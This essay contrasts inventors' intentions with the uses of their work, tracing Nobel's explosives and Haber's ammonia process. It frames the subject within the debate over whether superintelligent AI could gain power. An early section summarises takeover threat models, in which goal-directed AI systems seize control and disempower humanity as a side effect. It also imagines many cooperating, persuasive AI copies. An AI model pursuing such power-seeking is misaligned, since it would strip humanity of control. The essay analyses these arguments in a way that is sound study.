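# The gap between inventors' intentions and how their inventions were used

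## Why inventors come up in arguments about intelligence and power

An invention can change the world without giving its inventor what they wanted. The Swedish chemist and manufacturer Alfred Nobel (1833–1896) patented dynamite and left most of his fortune to fund prizes, including one for work towards peace. The German chemist Fritz Haber (1868–1934) worked out how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, a process now used to make much of the world's fertiliser, and then organised Germany's first large chlorine attack in 1915. The physicist Albert Einstein (1879–1955) signed the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have long written about the gap between what such people intended and what came of their work. Since the mid-2010s, both sides of a dispute about artificial intelligence have also cited scientists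 and inventors as evidence.

### The exchange

Some people worry that an AI much cleverer than any person might take power away from humanity. Sceptics reply that the cleverest people have not usually been the most powerful. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the *Financial Times* in 2023, in remarks reported by Futurism, that if the cleverest people wanted to dominate others, scientists like Einstein would have had wealth and power, but they had neither. He was mainly arguing that being clever does not make someone want to dominate. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) focuses instead on the ability to gain power, which he argues comes from authority and trust, and he points out that physicists do not run the world.

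In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that intelligence alone cannot overcome the practical and political obstacles to economic growth. He had listened to an engineer from a leading AI firm predict that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. People already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay more for one, workers at the water authority fear for their jobs, business owners do not want the streets dug up, the finance minister has other priorities, and in many places armed gangs make a living by reselling water. A very intelligent machine might understand all of these problems and still be unable to solve them. Fukuyama does not discuss machines seizing power, but the sceptics rely on the same gap between knowing what would work and being able to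 make it happen.

Their opponents have two replies, which need different evidence. One is that the sceptics have too narrow an idea of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in 2007 in *The Power of Intelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. People say that intelligence is no match for a gun, Yudkowsky complained, "as if guns had grown on trees". Human minds produced both guns and money, and charisma, which people like to contrast with intelligence, also resides in the brain. This is a good argument about the species, and it explains why humans keep lions in zoos rather than the reverse. It is much weaker when applied to individuals, since designing the first guns did not give people command over those who fired them.

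The other reply is that individual scientists and inventors have shaped the world more than most rulers have. Printing has reached nearly everyone, while few people today could name the archbishops who governed Mainz when Johannes Gutenberg was printing there. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, used Einstein as an example of such influence in the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), drawing the opposite lesson to LeCun's. Alexander wrote that it took only one Einstein, working at human speed, to lay the theoretical foundation for nuclear weapons, so anything a thousand times faster is a cause for concern. This overstates Einstein's role, since the physics behind the bomb came from many people. The economist John Maynard Keynes had made a similar claim for ideas in 1936, at the end of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. He wrote that the ideas of economists and political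 philosophers are more powerful than people commonly understand, and that the world "is ruled by little else".

The reply is that these people did not control what they started. Keynes almost concedes this when he writes that practical men who think themselves free of intellectual influence are usually the slaves of "some defunct economist". A dead economist cannot give orders, notice that his followers have misread him, or take the theory back. Gutenberg printed indulgences for the Church, and about fifty years after his death other printers used the same technique to spread Martin Luther's attack on indulgences. Gutenberg cannot have intended both uses. The researcher Katja Grace (2022) makes a related point about AI in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggesting that the products of an AI's thinking would go mostly to society or to the AI's owners.

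One can also doubt the comparison because an AI need not resemble a lone physicist. Alexander warned in 2016 against picturing AI systems as nerdy humans, brilliant with technology and hopeless with people, since persuasion is a skill like any other. A commenter on Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined thousands of cooperating copies of one system that combined a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. If such a system is possible, Einstein's lack of political power is little evidence of how much power it could have. The lives of inventors are relevant to a narrower claim, that someone who changes the world a great deal must for that reason have had power over it.

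That claim is hard to judge without a definition of "power", and Grace lists the vagueness of "power" and "control" among the weak spots in the case for AI risk. The people who reply to the sceptics ask how much someone changed the world, while those who make the rejoinder ask whether it changed in the way that person wanted.

### Two people and a forest fire

A camper leaves a campfire smouldering on a dry ridge and drives home. By the next evening, the fire has burned 4,000 hectares of forest. Across the valley, a fire chief has crews, bulldozers, a weather forecast and permission to light fires. She is burning a strip of scrub so that the main fire will find no fuel there.

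The camper and the chief both have **influence**, meaning the difference a person or system makes to what happens, whether or not anyone wanted it. Measured in hectares, the camper probably has more influence than the chief.

**Counterfactual influence** is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person or system. Suppose that lightning struck the same ridge that night and would have burned 3,500 of the same 4,000 hectares on its own. Every burnt tree still traces back to the campfire, but the camper's counterfactual influence is 4,000 − 3,500 = 500 hectares. If the lightning had come a week later, the camper's influence would mostly have been to burn nearly the same forest seven days sooner. That can still matter enormously to anyone who was in the forest when the campfire spread.

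Inventions add a further complication, because imagining history without the invention gives a different answer from imagining it without the inventor. The world would be very different without the telephone. But Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for one at the United States Patent Office on 14 February 1876, so telephones might have arrived at about the same time without Bell.

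**Goal-directed power** is the ability to bring about whichever of many possible outcomes one wants. We can test for it by asking whether the outcome would change if the person wanted something else. If the fire chief decides to save the sawmill instead of the orchard, she moves her crews and the orchard burns. If the camper, watching the news at home, wishes the fire would spare the orchard, his wish has no effect on the fire. AI researchers have defined this idea mathematically, but the everyday version is enough to distinguish the chief's power from the camper's effect on events.

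The words "across many possible wants" rule out luck. If the camper had happened to want that ridge bare, he would have got his wish without being any more powerful. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, offer the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as someone whose goal lets you predict the result. An ordinary player cannot guess Carlsen's moves but can be confident of losing, probably even if Carlsen starts the game a rook down. This is a very pure form of goal-directed power, but a narrow one, since skill at chess does not help with other goals such as getting a water main laid.

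An inventor's case needs one more term, because other people take an invention and use it. **Control of use** is an inventor's continuing ability to decide who uses an invention, for what, and whether its use stops. An inventor can have nearly complete control on the day of the discovery and almost none five years later. Suppose that before the camper leaves, twenty neighbours come up the ridge and each carries off a burning branch. He could have refused the first neighbour, or asked what the branch was for. Once all twenty have gone home, pouring water on the original campfire won't put out the branches they took.

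An inventor can get rich from an invention without controlling how it is used. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified designer of Bitcoin, who posted the design to a cryptography forum, kept a large store of the coins and became a multibillionaire on paper. Money helps with almost any aim, so a fortune of that size gives anyone willing to spend it a good deal of goal-directed power. But it does not let Nakamoto decide who uses Bitcoin or what they buy with it. Conversely, an inventor might have a firm veto over one device and very little say in anything else.

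### What people aim at, expect and miss

A fire chief burns a strip of scrub to protect a sawmill. The strip protects the sawmill, which is the **intended** effect. The smoke also closes the main road for a day, a **foreseen** effect that she expected and accepted but did not aim for. In November, heavy rain brings the bare slope down onto a barn, an **unforeseen** effect that she did not expect.

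An effect is intended, rather than merely foreseen, if the plan would have failed without it. The chief would have been delighted if the wind had carried the smoke out to sea, but she would have failed if the sawmill had burned. This test doesn't settle whether an effect was good or who should answer for it. Unforeseen effects can be welcome, and people often blame someone who foresaw harm and went ahead anyway.

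The distinction matters for AI because the worried side fears a disaster in which AI systems pursuing their own goals seize power and disempower humanity. An account of how this could happen is called a **takeover threat model**. Grace outlines a common version in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be very bad for people, and such systems could take control of the future. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most likely outcome as an AI that uses up the Earth's resources pursuing some goal and wipes out humanity in the process.

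The AI in that story is not hostile to people. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die "as a side effect". In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Yudkowsky telling the journalist Ezra Klein that people who build a skyscraper where there was an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. In the terms above, the ants' deaths are at most a foreseen effect.

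The AI in this story differs from the camper because, like the builders, it achieves its goal. The builders wanted a skyscraper on that spot and had the means to put one there, and if they had cared about ants they could have built it across the street. The harm is a side effect of their power to achieve their goals, which they have whether or not anyone intends the harm. So when an invention kills people its inventor never meant to hurt, that alone doesn't tell us whether he resembles the camper or the builders. We also need to know whether he achieved what he set out to do.

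### Three questions for each case

1. How much did the invention change?
2. Did the inventor want that change?
3. Could the inventor have redirected or stopped it?

An inventor who changed a great deal, wanted the change and could have redirected it supports the people who cite inventors against the sceptics. If the change was just as large but the inventor didn't want it and couldn't have redirected it, the case supports the sceptics' rejoinder. Real cases are likely to be mixed, and two inventions by the same person may support different sides.

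The first question calls for both of the subtractions described above. Imagining the world without the invention shows how much it mattered, while imagining the world without the inventor shows how much he mattered. The inventor's importance depends on who else was working on the problem and how close they were to solving it. Estimates of his importance are always partly guesswork, because nobody can rerun history without him.

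Wants are also difficult to judge because people have several at once (money, reputation, victory for their country, the pleasure of solving the problem) and may achieve only some of them. People also change their minds, and they describe their intentions differently once they know the outcome. An inventor's writings from before the outcome was known are therefore better evidence of intention than his later statements, and far better than the claims of admirers or enemies. This matters a good deal with famous inventors, who tend to attract stories of remorse.

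The answer to the third question depends on when it is asked. An inventor may be able to keep a discovery secret in the first month and refuse a licence in the second year, but by the tenth year may only be able to write to the newspapers. Someone who cannot stop an invention's use may still be able to redirect it, for example by influencing who gets it first. Refusing achieves little if a rival would have agreed, so even an inventor with a complete veto over their own work may have had no way to keep the invention out of the world.

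## Alfred Nobel and explosives, 1863 to 1896

### From nitroglycerin to dynamite

In 1847 Ascanio Sobrero, a chemist in Turin, made nitroglycerin by stirring drops of glycerin into a cooled mixture of nitric and sulfuric acids. When he heated a drop of the oily liquid in a test tube, it exploded and scarred his face for life. He warned when he published the discovery that nobody could handle the liquid safely. Sachs (2024), in *Between Research and Responsibility*, quotes his later remark that he was almost ashamed to admit to the discovery when he thought of the people nitroglycerin had killed.

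In *Alfred Nobel* (1996), the historian of science Tore Frängsmyr says that Nobel probably heard about nitroglycerin in Paris in the early 1850s, because he trained there under the chemist who had taught Sobrero. Nobel's father made naval mines for Russia during the Crimean War, and when peace ruined the business in 1856, the sons had to find something else to make. Nikolai Zinin, one of their old chemistry teachers, suggested nitroglycerin. The story goes that Zinin poured a few drops on an anvil and struck them with a hammer, and only the liquid under the hammer exploded.

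Nitroglycerin exploded too easily by accident, and a batch that grew too warm during manufacture could blow up the whole workshop. It was also too hard to set off on purpose. A miner who filled a borehole with the liquid and lit a fuse could not rely on it to explode.

Nobel dealt with the unreliable fuse first. In October 1863 he patented a mixture of nitroglycerin and black gunpowder, which he called blasting oil. The next year he patented a detonator, a hollow wooden plug filled with gunpowder that sat in the nitroglycerin at the end of a fuse. The shock of the small gunpowder explosion set off all the liquid at once, which a flame did not do reliably. In 1865 he replaced the wood with metal. Blasting caps still work on much the same principle.

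Accidents continued to kill people. In September 1864 an explosion at Nobel's factory in Stockholm killed his younger brother Emil and four others. The authorities barred him from experimenting inside the city, so he moved his experiments to a barge on a lake. Within a month of the accident he founded his first company, and the Swedish State Railways ordered blasting oil for a tunnel in Stockholm, perhaps because the explosion had shown how powerful it was. His German factory blew up in 1866 while he was in America, and nitroglycerin exploded by accident in San Francisco, Panama and Australia.

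Nobel solved this by soaking the nitroglycerin into kieselguhr, a porous earth that he found on the moors near Hamburg. This made a paste that workers could knead into rods and push into a drill hole. It did not explode when they dropped it or even set fire to it, only when they used a blasting cap. The blast was weaker than that of pure nitroglycerin, since the earth took up room and contributed nothing. Nobel patented the paste in 1867 as dynamite. According to Sachs, he made 11 tons of it that year and 3,120 tons in 1874.

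In 1875 Nobel recovered the strength that nitroglycerin had lost when mixed with earth to make dynamite. He replaced the earth with nitrocellulose, an explosive made by treating cotton or another plant fibre with nitric acid. The new mixture, blasting gelatin, was more powerful than dynamite and resisted water better, which was a great help in wet tunnels.

### Tunnels, bombs and guns

Most dynamite was used to blast rock. Engineers used it in the 1870s to drive the Gotthard railway tunnel through the Swiss Alps, and miners, harbour builders and railway companies bought it in large quantities. The Panama Canal is a much better example of its use than the Suez Canal, which popular accounts often include. Labourers and dredgers had been digging the Suez Canal since 1859, and it opened in 1869, only two years after the dynamite patents.

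Armies found some uses for it too. Peter Nobel (2001), in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize*, passes on hearsay that the Germans used dynamite against France in 1870. It suited soldiers who had a bridge to demolish better than it suited gunners, because the jolt of firing could set off a dynamite shell while it was still in the gun. (Peter Nobel, a descendant of Alfred's brother Ludvig, once ran the Swedish Red Cross.)

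Dynamite suited assassins for the same reasons quarrymen liked it. It was powerful for its size and unlikely to explode while being carried. In February 1880 the Russian revolutionary Stepan Khalturin exploded dynamite beneath a dining room in the Winter Palace, missing Tsar Alexander II and killing eleven other people. Irish republicans bombed the Tower of London and the House of Commons on the same afternoon in January 1885. Nobody has suggested that Nobel wanted these attacks, but his companies kept selling dynamite after the first few, when he must have expected more.

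Nobel intended ballistite for use in guns, and armies used it that way. Dynamite detonates, so a charge of it behind a bullet would shatter the gun. A propellant has to burn very fast without detonating, so that the gas drives the bullet along the barrel. Gunpowder does this, but its smoke hid the enemy and showed where the shot had come from. In 1887 Nobel applied for a patent on a new combination of nitroglycerin and nitrocellulose that burned fast without detonating, gave almost no smoke and was much stronger than gunpowder. Its obvious customers were armies. When Italy bought it, the French press treated Nobel, who was living in Paris, as a traitor, and in 1891 he moved to San Remo on the Italian coast.

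A biographical sketch published by H. W. Wilson describes Nobel as strongly opposed to the military use of his inventions, citing his remark, about three years before he died, that he wished all guns could be sent to hell. He may well have meant it, but he had already designed a powder for guns, and about a year after the remark he bought a factory that made guns.

### The weapon that would end war

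The Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner recorded Nobel's best-known remarks on this subject, which he made in conversation. In 1876, she answered his advertisement for a secretary and housekeeper and spent about a week in Paris before leaving to get married. In the *Memoirs of Bertha von Suttner* (1910), she recalls him saying that he wished he could produce "a substance or a machine" so devastating that wars would become impossible.

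The other remark dates from 1892, when she and her husband visited him in Zurich after a peace congress in Bern. When she admired the grand villas around the city, Nobel said that silkworms had spun them all. She answered that dynamite might well pay better than silk but was less innocent. Nobel replied that his factories might end war "even sooner than your Congresses". He thought civilised nations would probably recoil and disband their troops once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second.

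Later writers have altered this exchange. Andrews (2016), in *Did a Premature Obituary Inspire the Nobel Prize?*, says Nobel wrote the remark in an 1890 letter. The Library of Congress (2015) quotes a version in which his dynamite, rather than his factories, will bring peace sooner than a thousand conventions. The change to dynamite makes him sound more foolish than he was, since a stick of dynamite could not destroy an army corps.

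Von Suttner published her account more than thirty years after the first conversation, and she had a cause to promote. Still, Peter Nobel finds the same belief in deterrence expressed often in Alfred's letters to her, so she probably did not invent it. It is less clear how much weight Alfred put on it. He made the remark about his factories in retort to a jibe about dynamite, and when he wrote about peace at length he suggested other methods. In 1891, when he sent her money for the movement, he complained that it lacked a programme more than funds. He proposed an obligatory armistice, which he thought would calm quarrelling governments nine times out of ten. In January 1893 he wrote to her that all states should agree to turn together against the first aggressor. This is also deterrence, but it relies on the number of enemies an aggressor would face and does not need a new weapon.

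Nobody properly tried Nobel's ideas of an armistice and an alliance against aggressors in his lifetime or for some time afterwards. His hope that his factories would deter war failed in 1914. By then every large European army used smokeless powder, and governments knew that modern rifles and artillery would kill on a huge scale, but they still went to war. Some nine million soldiers died. Von Suttner had died on 21 June 1914, about five weeks before the fighting started, while her colleagues were preparing a peace congress in Vienna for that September.

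One can defend Nobel on the grounds that his theory was about a weapon that could annihilate an army in a second, and no such weapon existed yet. The guns of 1914 destroyed army corps over weeks and months, which left armies time to dig trenches and call up more men. But this also means that nothing Nobel made could be expected to bring peace in the way he described, and that each improvement short of such a weapon just made war more deadly. The atomic bomb later put a version of his idea at the centre of several countries' defence policies, so The Diplomat's *Alfred Nobel, Technology, and the End of War* (2021) seems to go too far in claiming that few people still believe more destructive weapons make war unthinkable.

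### Bofors and the cordite case

In 1894 Nobel bought Bofors, a Swedish ironworks and gun factory. According to Peter Nobel, Alfred wanted better facilities for testing explosives and guns than he had at San Remo, thought a country that meant to defend itself needed its own arms industry, and hoped to compete with English and German firms abroad. Alfred also wrote to a friend that he wished a new Mephisto would enrich hell with other arms producers, whom he called evildoers. Peter Nobel concludes that Alfred saw himself as an inventor and therefore different from them.

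Nobel could decide what his own factory made and whom it supplied, but he had much less say over how other people used his ideas, as he had recently learned in Britain. In the late 1880s he gave information about ballistite to the chemists Frederick Abel and James Dewar, members of a government committee looking for a smokeless powder. In 1889 Abel and Dewar patented their own powder, cordite, which the British forces adopted. Like ballistite, it combined nitroglycerin with nitrocellulose, and it also contained a little petroleum jelly.

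Nobel's British company sued for infringement. The case depended on the wording Nobel had chosen for his patent, which specified nitrocellulose of the well-known soluble kind. Cordite contained guncotton, a more heavily nitrated and insoluble kind. The company lost in the High Court and again on appeal, though one of the appeal judges, Lord Justice Kay, sympathised with Nobel and compared his rivals to a dwarf who climbs on a giant's back and sees further than the giant. The House of Lords rejected the company's final appeal in 1895.

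Winning the patent case might have earned Nobel a royalty on every pound of cordite, but it would not have let him keep smokeless powder out of British guns. Under the Patents Act of 1883, British government departments could use a patented invention on terms that the Treasury would settle if the two sides failed to agree.

### The missing obituary

The usual explanation for the Nobel Prizes is that Alfred read his own obituary. When his brother Ludvig died at Cannes in 1888, a French newspaper confused the two and ran the headline "The merchant of death is dead". Alfred was appalled and resolved to leave his money to a better cause. Smithsonian Magazine's *Blame Sloppy Journalism for the Nobel Prizes* and National Geographic's *The explosive origins of the Nobel Prizes* both tell this story, and the second gives the headline in French.

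Nobody has produced the newspaper. Chamblee54's *L'Idiotie Quotadine* (2025) notes that the headline in the picture circulating online is in English. The paper it supposedly comes from has a name that means something like "Daily Idiocy". In a reply that axbom quotes on Twitter, the Nobel Prize's web team told a member of the public that all the research into the story had turned up no documentation. Sachs traces the story to biographies by Nicholas Halasz (1959) and Kenne Fant (1991).

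In April 1888 *Le Figaro* mistakenly reported that Mr Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, had died at Cannes, and said he could not easily pass for a benefactor of humanity. The notice is hostile, but it runs to only a few lines and does not call him a merchant of death. Sachs doubts that it would have shaken Nobel, who was used to rough treatment from the French press. This doubt and the legend that the notice prompted the Peace Prize both rest on guesses about Nobel's feelings. Peter Nobel is more careful. He finds no evidence that a bad conscience lay behind the prize, and adds that we therefore cannot be sure either way.

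Other explanations for the prizes are better documented. In 1868 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Nobel and his father a prize for discoveries of practical value to humanity, and Frängsmyr thinks the will echoes that wording. Nobel read widely and wrote poems and plays, which may account for the literature prize. He also disapproved of inherited wealth. Von Suttner remembered him arguing in Zurich that the children of the rich should get enough for a good education and to keep them from want, and that large fortunes should go back to the community.

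Bertha von Suttner is the most likely influence on Nobel's decision to create the Peace Prize. In Zurich he told her that if she could inform and convince him, he would "do something great for the movement". A few months later, in his letter of January 1893, he proposed a prize for whoever did most to advance peace in Europe. Fredrik Heffermehl, whose book on the Peace Prize Andrews cites, takes the will as conclusive evidence that she had persuaded him. That seems too strong, since Nobel already had pacifist leanings before he met her, but the dates fit her influence much better than that of a newspaper notice five years earlier.

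### The will

Nobel had no say in how buyers used the explosives he sold. In his will, he instead set out to pay people every year, indefinitely, for work he wanted done. The idea took several drafts. His 1893 letter proposed awarding the peace prize every five years and only six times, because he thought the world would relapse into barbarism if nobody had reformed the international system within thirty years. A will of March 1893 left 37 per cent of his property to relatives, friends and a few institutions, including the Austrian peace society. The rest was to fund awards for discoveries and intellectual work, with particular consideration for people who fought prejudice against a European peace tribunal.

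Alfred Nobel signed his third and last will in Paris on 27 November 1895. In it he dropped the tribunal and most of the bequests to relatives, and divided the income from his estate into five prizes. One was for the person who had done the most or the best work for fraternity between nations, for abolishing or reducing standing armies, and for holding and promoting peace congresses. A committee of five, elected by the Norwegian parliament, would choose its winner.

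Nobel wrote his will without a lawyer. Peter Nobel attributes this to an important lawsuit that Alfred felt he had lost unfairly, almost certainly the cordite case. His executors had trouble carrying out the will because nobody was sure which country had been his legal residence, and he had not specified how to set up a foundation or manage its money. His chief executor, the young engineer Ragnar Sohlman, hurried to get Nobel's assets out of France before anyone could claim them. History News Network's *Alfred Nobel and the Prize That Almost Didn't Happen* quotes Sohlman's account of riding through Paris in a cab, sitting on Nobel's millions with a revolver ready.

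The Swedish side of the family threatened to contest the will and settled for about six per cent of the estate. King Oscar II, who was furious that Norwegians would award the Peace Prize, urged Ludvig's son Emmanuel to join the challenge, but Emmanuel refused. The first prizes followed in 1901. If Sohlman had acted more slowly or Emmanuel had joined the challenge, there might be no Nobel Prizes.

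People still disagree about whether the Peace Prize has followed Nobel's intentions. History Today's *How the Nobel Peace Prize Lost its Way* argues that he wanted to change the international system through global disarmament based on global law, and that the prize has become something else. The critical book *Fame or shame?*, which Books from Norway presents in translation, complains that everyone turns up to the ceremony in Oslo except Alfred Nobel. The wording of the will gives the critics a good case, because two of the three kinds of work it lists concern armies and peace congresses, and many winners have had little to do with either.

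The committee's defenders can point to the remaining phrase, "fraternity between nations", which is broad. Nobel did not say how to weigh his three criteria against one another, or what to do when peace congresses went out of fashion. In 2012 the Stockholm authority that supervises foundations examined the critics' complaint and closed the case without acting. Peter Nobel accepts that some winners did not deserve the prize and reports the anger over the 1973 award to Henry Kissinger and Lê Đức Thọ, but he thinks the prize has done much more good than harm. Even if he is right, that good may not be the kind its founder had in mind.

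### What Nobel changed, wanted and could stop

Nobel probably made more difference to mining and tunnelling than to war. In the sixteen years between Sobrero's discovery of nitroglycerin and Nobel's first patent, nobody turned it into a dependable industrial explosive. Sachs may be right to call dynamite inevitable, but a delay of even five or ten years would have slowed railway construction and led to more deaths among quarrymen. Smokeless powder had other inventors. The French chemist Paul Vieille made one in 1884, three years before Nobel applied for his patent on ballistite, and the French army soon had a rifle designed to fire it. The armies of 1914 would almost certainly have had smokeless powder without Nobel.

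Nobel wanted a reliable explosive and a profitable business, and he achieved both. By the time he wrote his will, he had nearly a hundred factories. He also wanted armies to buy ballistite, and some did. He had far less success in his hope for peace between nations.

Nobel's best chance to stop dynamite came in 1864. If he had given up after Emil's death, it might have appeared some time later than it did. His patents let him choose who could make dynamite for a while after 1867, but British patents then lasted fourteen years, so his control in Britain ended in 1881. He never had control over dynamite once a customer had taken it away. He could have refused to develop ballistite or sell it to Italy, but France would still have had Vieille's powder, and its rivals would have wanted a similar powder.

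## Fritz Haber, ammonia and poison gas, 1904 to 1945

Fritz Haber's aims, and his control over how his work was used, differed across four cases that popular accounts tend to conflate: fertiliser, explosives, the poison gas of the First World War, and the pesticide that the SS used for mass murder in the Second. Ammonia was used to make both the fertiliser and the explosives. The chlorine released at Ypres came from common salt, not the ammonia process, and the pesticide was a form of cyanide.

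### Ammonia from air

Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the air, but most plants cannot use it in that form because the two atoms in each molecule are tightly bound. They need nitrogen already combined with another element, as in ammonia (NH₃) and nitrates. In 1900 the main commercial source was saltpetre, a nitrate that labourers dug from the Chilean desert. The British chemist William Crookes had warned in 1898 that the deposits would run out and leave the world short of wheat. Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, notes that guesses about the remaining supply ranged from twenty years to more than a century.

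Haber took up the problem in 1904 at the technical university in Karlsruhe, after two brothers who ran a chemical firm in Vienna asked him to look into it. The reaction he studied is simple to write down:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means that ammonia forms and breaks up at the same time, until the mixture settles at a fixed proportion. Forming ammonia gives off heat, so a hotter mixture settles with less of it. Pressure has the opposite effect. Four molecules of gas on the left become two on the right, and squeezing a gas favours the side with fewer molecules. Haber (1924), in *Fünf Vorträge aus den Jahren 1920*, a volume of his lectures, gives the share of ammonia in the settled mixture:

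| Temperature | At 1 atmosphere | At 200 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|
| 200 °C | 15.3% | 85.8% |
| 300 °C | 2.2% | 62.8% |
| 500 °C | 0.13% | 17.6% |
| 600 °C | 0.05% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 °C | 0.004% | 0.9% |

According to these figures, a cool mixture under high pressure would yield the most ammonia, but nitrogen barely reacts when cool. A catalyst speeds up the reaction without changing the final proportions, so a good one lets a chemist work at a lower temperature, where the final mixture contains more ammonia. In 1905 Haber knew of no catalyst that worked quickly at 300 °C, thought high pressure impractical for industry, and gave up on ammonia for three years.

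Haber returned to ammonia partly because of a quarrel with the physical chemist Walther Nernst, who announced in 1907 that Haber's measurements were badly wrong. Haber repeated them with Robert Le Rossignol, a young chemist from Jersey who was very good at building apparatus, and they turned to high pressure. They chose 200 atmospheres because their compressor could conveniently reach it. They tested metals as catalysts and found that osmium and uranium worked better, at between 500 and 600 °C. Only about 8 per cent of the gas became ammonia on each pass, so they cooled the mixture until the ammonia turned liquid, drew it off, and pumped the remaining gas round again. The hot gas leaving the reactor warmed the fresh gas coming in.

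In July 1909 Haber and Le Rossignol showed their ammonia machine to visitors from BASF, a large dye manufacturer. A bolt gave way under the pressure, and Carl Bosch, the firm's nitrogen specialist, had to leave before Le Rossignol could repair it. His colleague Alwin Mittasch stayed until the next day and saw the machine produce liquid ammonia.

Haber's apparatus stood less than a metre high, and BASF had to scale it up to a factory. The company bought about 100 grams of osmium for the catalyst, probably most of the world's supply at the time, but this was too little for industrial production. According to Travis, Mittasch's team ran more than two thousand tests before settling on iron with small amounts of other substances. Bosch had a harder problem, because his steel reactors kept bursting. He found that hot, compressed hydrogen was getting into the steel and removing the carbon that made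 it strong. He lined the reactor with soft iron, which had little carbon to lose, and made small holes in the outer steel wall so that hydrogen seeping through the lining could escape harmlessly. He also needed cheap hydrogen, which he made from coal and steam and then purified. The works at Oppau, near Ludwigshafen, started up in September 1913 and made twenty tons of ammonia a day.

### How many people the process feeds

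By the usual estimate, synthetic fertiliser now feeds a little under half of humanity, or about four billion people. Researchers work out how much of the nitrogen in our food comes from synthetic fertiliser, or how far harvests would fall without it, and convert the result into the number of people it would feed on an average diet. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed* draws on a 2008 study by Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues and on the work of the energy historian Vaclav Smil. It assumes that the share has stayed at 48 per cent since 2008, which gives about 4.0 billion people in a world population of roughly 8.3 billion. A separate study by Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli estimated 3.8 billion for 2019, so the assumption looks reasonable.

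Four billion people would not necessarily starve without the process, because the calculation holds everything else constant, including how much meat people eat and how much food they throw away. Friedrich's *Fritz Haber at one hundred fifty* cites a later estimate by Erisman that natural sources of nitrogen could feed six billion people if nobody wasted food or overate. That seems hard to achieve, but it shows how much the answer depends on what else can change. The figure of four billion also measures the importance of the invention. Haber's own importance must be smaller, since other people were looking for the same thing.

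Haber wanted industry to use his ammonia process, and he knew that fertiliser was its main market. In his Nobel lecture he said that practical usefulness was not the goal of his experiments, but that he would hardly have pursued them so far if he had not believed that the economy needed more nitrogen. This seems to understate his interest in practical use. According to Bosch's own Nobel lecture (Bosch, 1932), Haber approached BASF in 1908 and suggested that it try to make ammonia under high pressure. Haber also took royalties, of which he gave Le Rossignol 40 per cent.

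Haber is less likely to have expected the pollution. Friedrich reports that only 4 to 14 per cent of the fixed nitrogen ends up in food, with meat at the bottom of the range. Much of the rest escapes into soil, water and air, where it reduces biodiversity.

### From fertiliser to explosives

Nitrates were as important to armies as to farmers. TNT, nitroglycerin and the nitrocellulose in smokeless powder all require nitric acid, which German manufacturers made mainly from Chilean saltpetre. The acid can also be made from ammonia. Ammonia burned in air over a suitable catalyst gives nitric oxide, which reacts with more oxygen and water to form nitric acid.

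Some people saw the military implications well before 1914. Travis quotes a 1903 newspaper article in which the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned that a country cut off from Chile's few harbours would be almost incapable of fighting. Ostwald had already patented a way to turn ammonia into nitric acid, and a colliery in the Ruhr was using it on a small scale by 1908. BASF began its own research on the conversion in about 1912 or 1913, but this is weak evidence of preparation for war, because dye makers also needed nitric acid. Haber can hardly have missed a warning published in a newspaper, but nothing in this record suggests that he worked on ammonia to make explosives.

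The German army expected a short war and had not asked where its nitric acid would come from in a long one. In 1920 Haber told an audience of officers that before the war the general, the scholar and the engineer had lived in the same house and greeted each other on the stairs, but never exchanged ideas. He said that by the autumn of 1914 every expert could see that Germany would have to stop fighting in the spring of 1915 unless it found another source of nitric acid.

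Haber volunteered in August 1914 and was soon advising the War Ministry. He and the chemist Emil Fischer warned officials about the coming shortage. In October Bosch promised that BASF could make nitric acid from ammonia by the following spring. On 8 December the British navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, which ended any hope of direct shipments from Chile. Haber negotiated a contract with BASF on the government's behalf. It was completed in January 1915 and gave the firm six million marks towards a huge expansion. Travis thinks Haber favoured BASF over its rivals. BASF owned his process and paid him royalties, so he had a private interest as well as a patriotic one.

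Haber's discovery cannot have kept Germany from collapsing in the first three months of the war, although the physicist Max Planck said at a memorial meeting in 1935 that it had. In 1913 Haber's process supplied 4,000 of the 222,500 tons of nitrogen that Germany consumed, less than 2 per cent, and BASF did not start producing concentrated nitric acid until May 1915, nine months into the war. Haber told the officers that Germany got through the first emergency on ammonia from its coke ovens. Calcium cyanamide, made by heating calcium carbide in nitrogen, also supplied a great deal of ammonia. Even in 1918 BASF was making only 140 tons of nitric acid a day, while the dye firm Hoechst was making 375, partly from BASF's ammonia.

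Haber's process mattered more as the war went on. BASF built a second, larger plant at Leuna, out of reach of French bombers, and the plant shipped its first ammonia in April 1917. By the end of the war the two plants were making 650 tons a day. This output probably helped Germany fight for longer, though nobody can say by how many months.

Ammonia used to make munitions was unavailable for fertilizer. *Bread and Bombs from Air*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (the successor to Haber's old university), links this to failed harvests and the deaths of about 800,000 Germans from malnutrition. The blockade also kept out imported food, so the munitions industry accounts for only part of those deaths.

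Haber received his Nobel Prize in June 1920. The presentation speech (Ekstrand, 1920, *Award ceremony speech*) opens with the fertility of the soil, and according to Friedrich, nobody at the proceedings mentioned explosives or gas.

### Chlorine at Ypres

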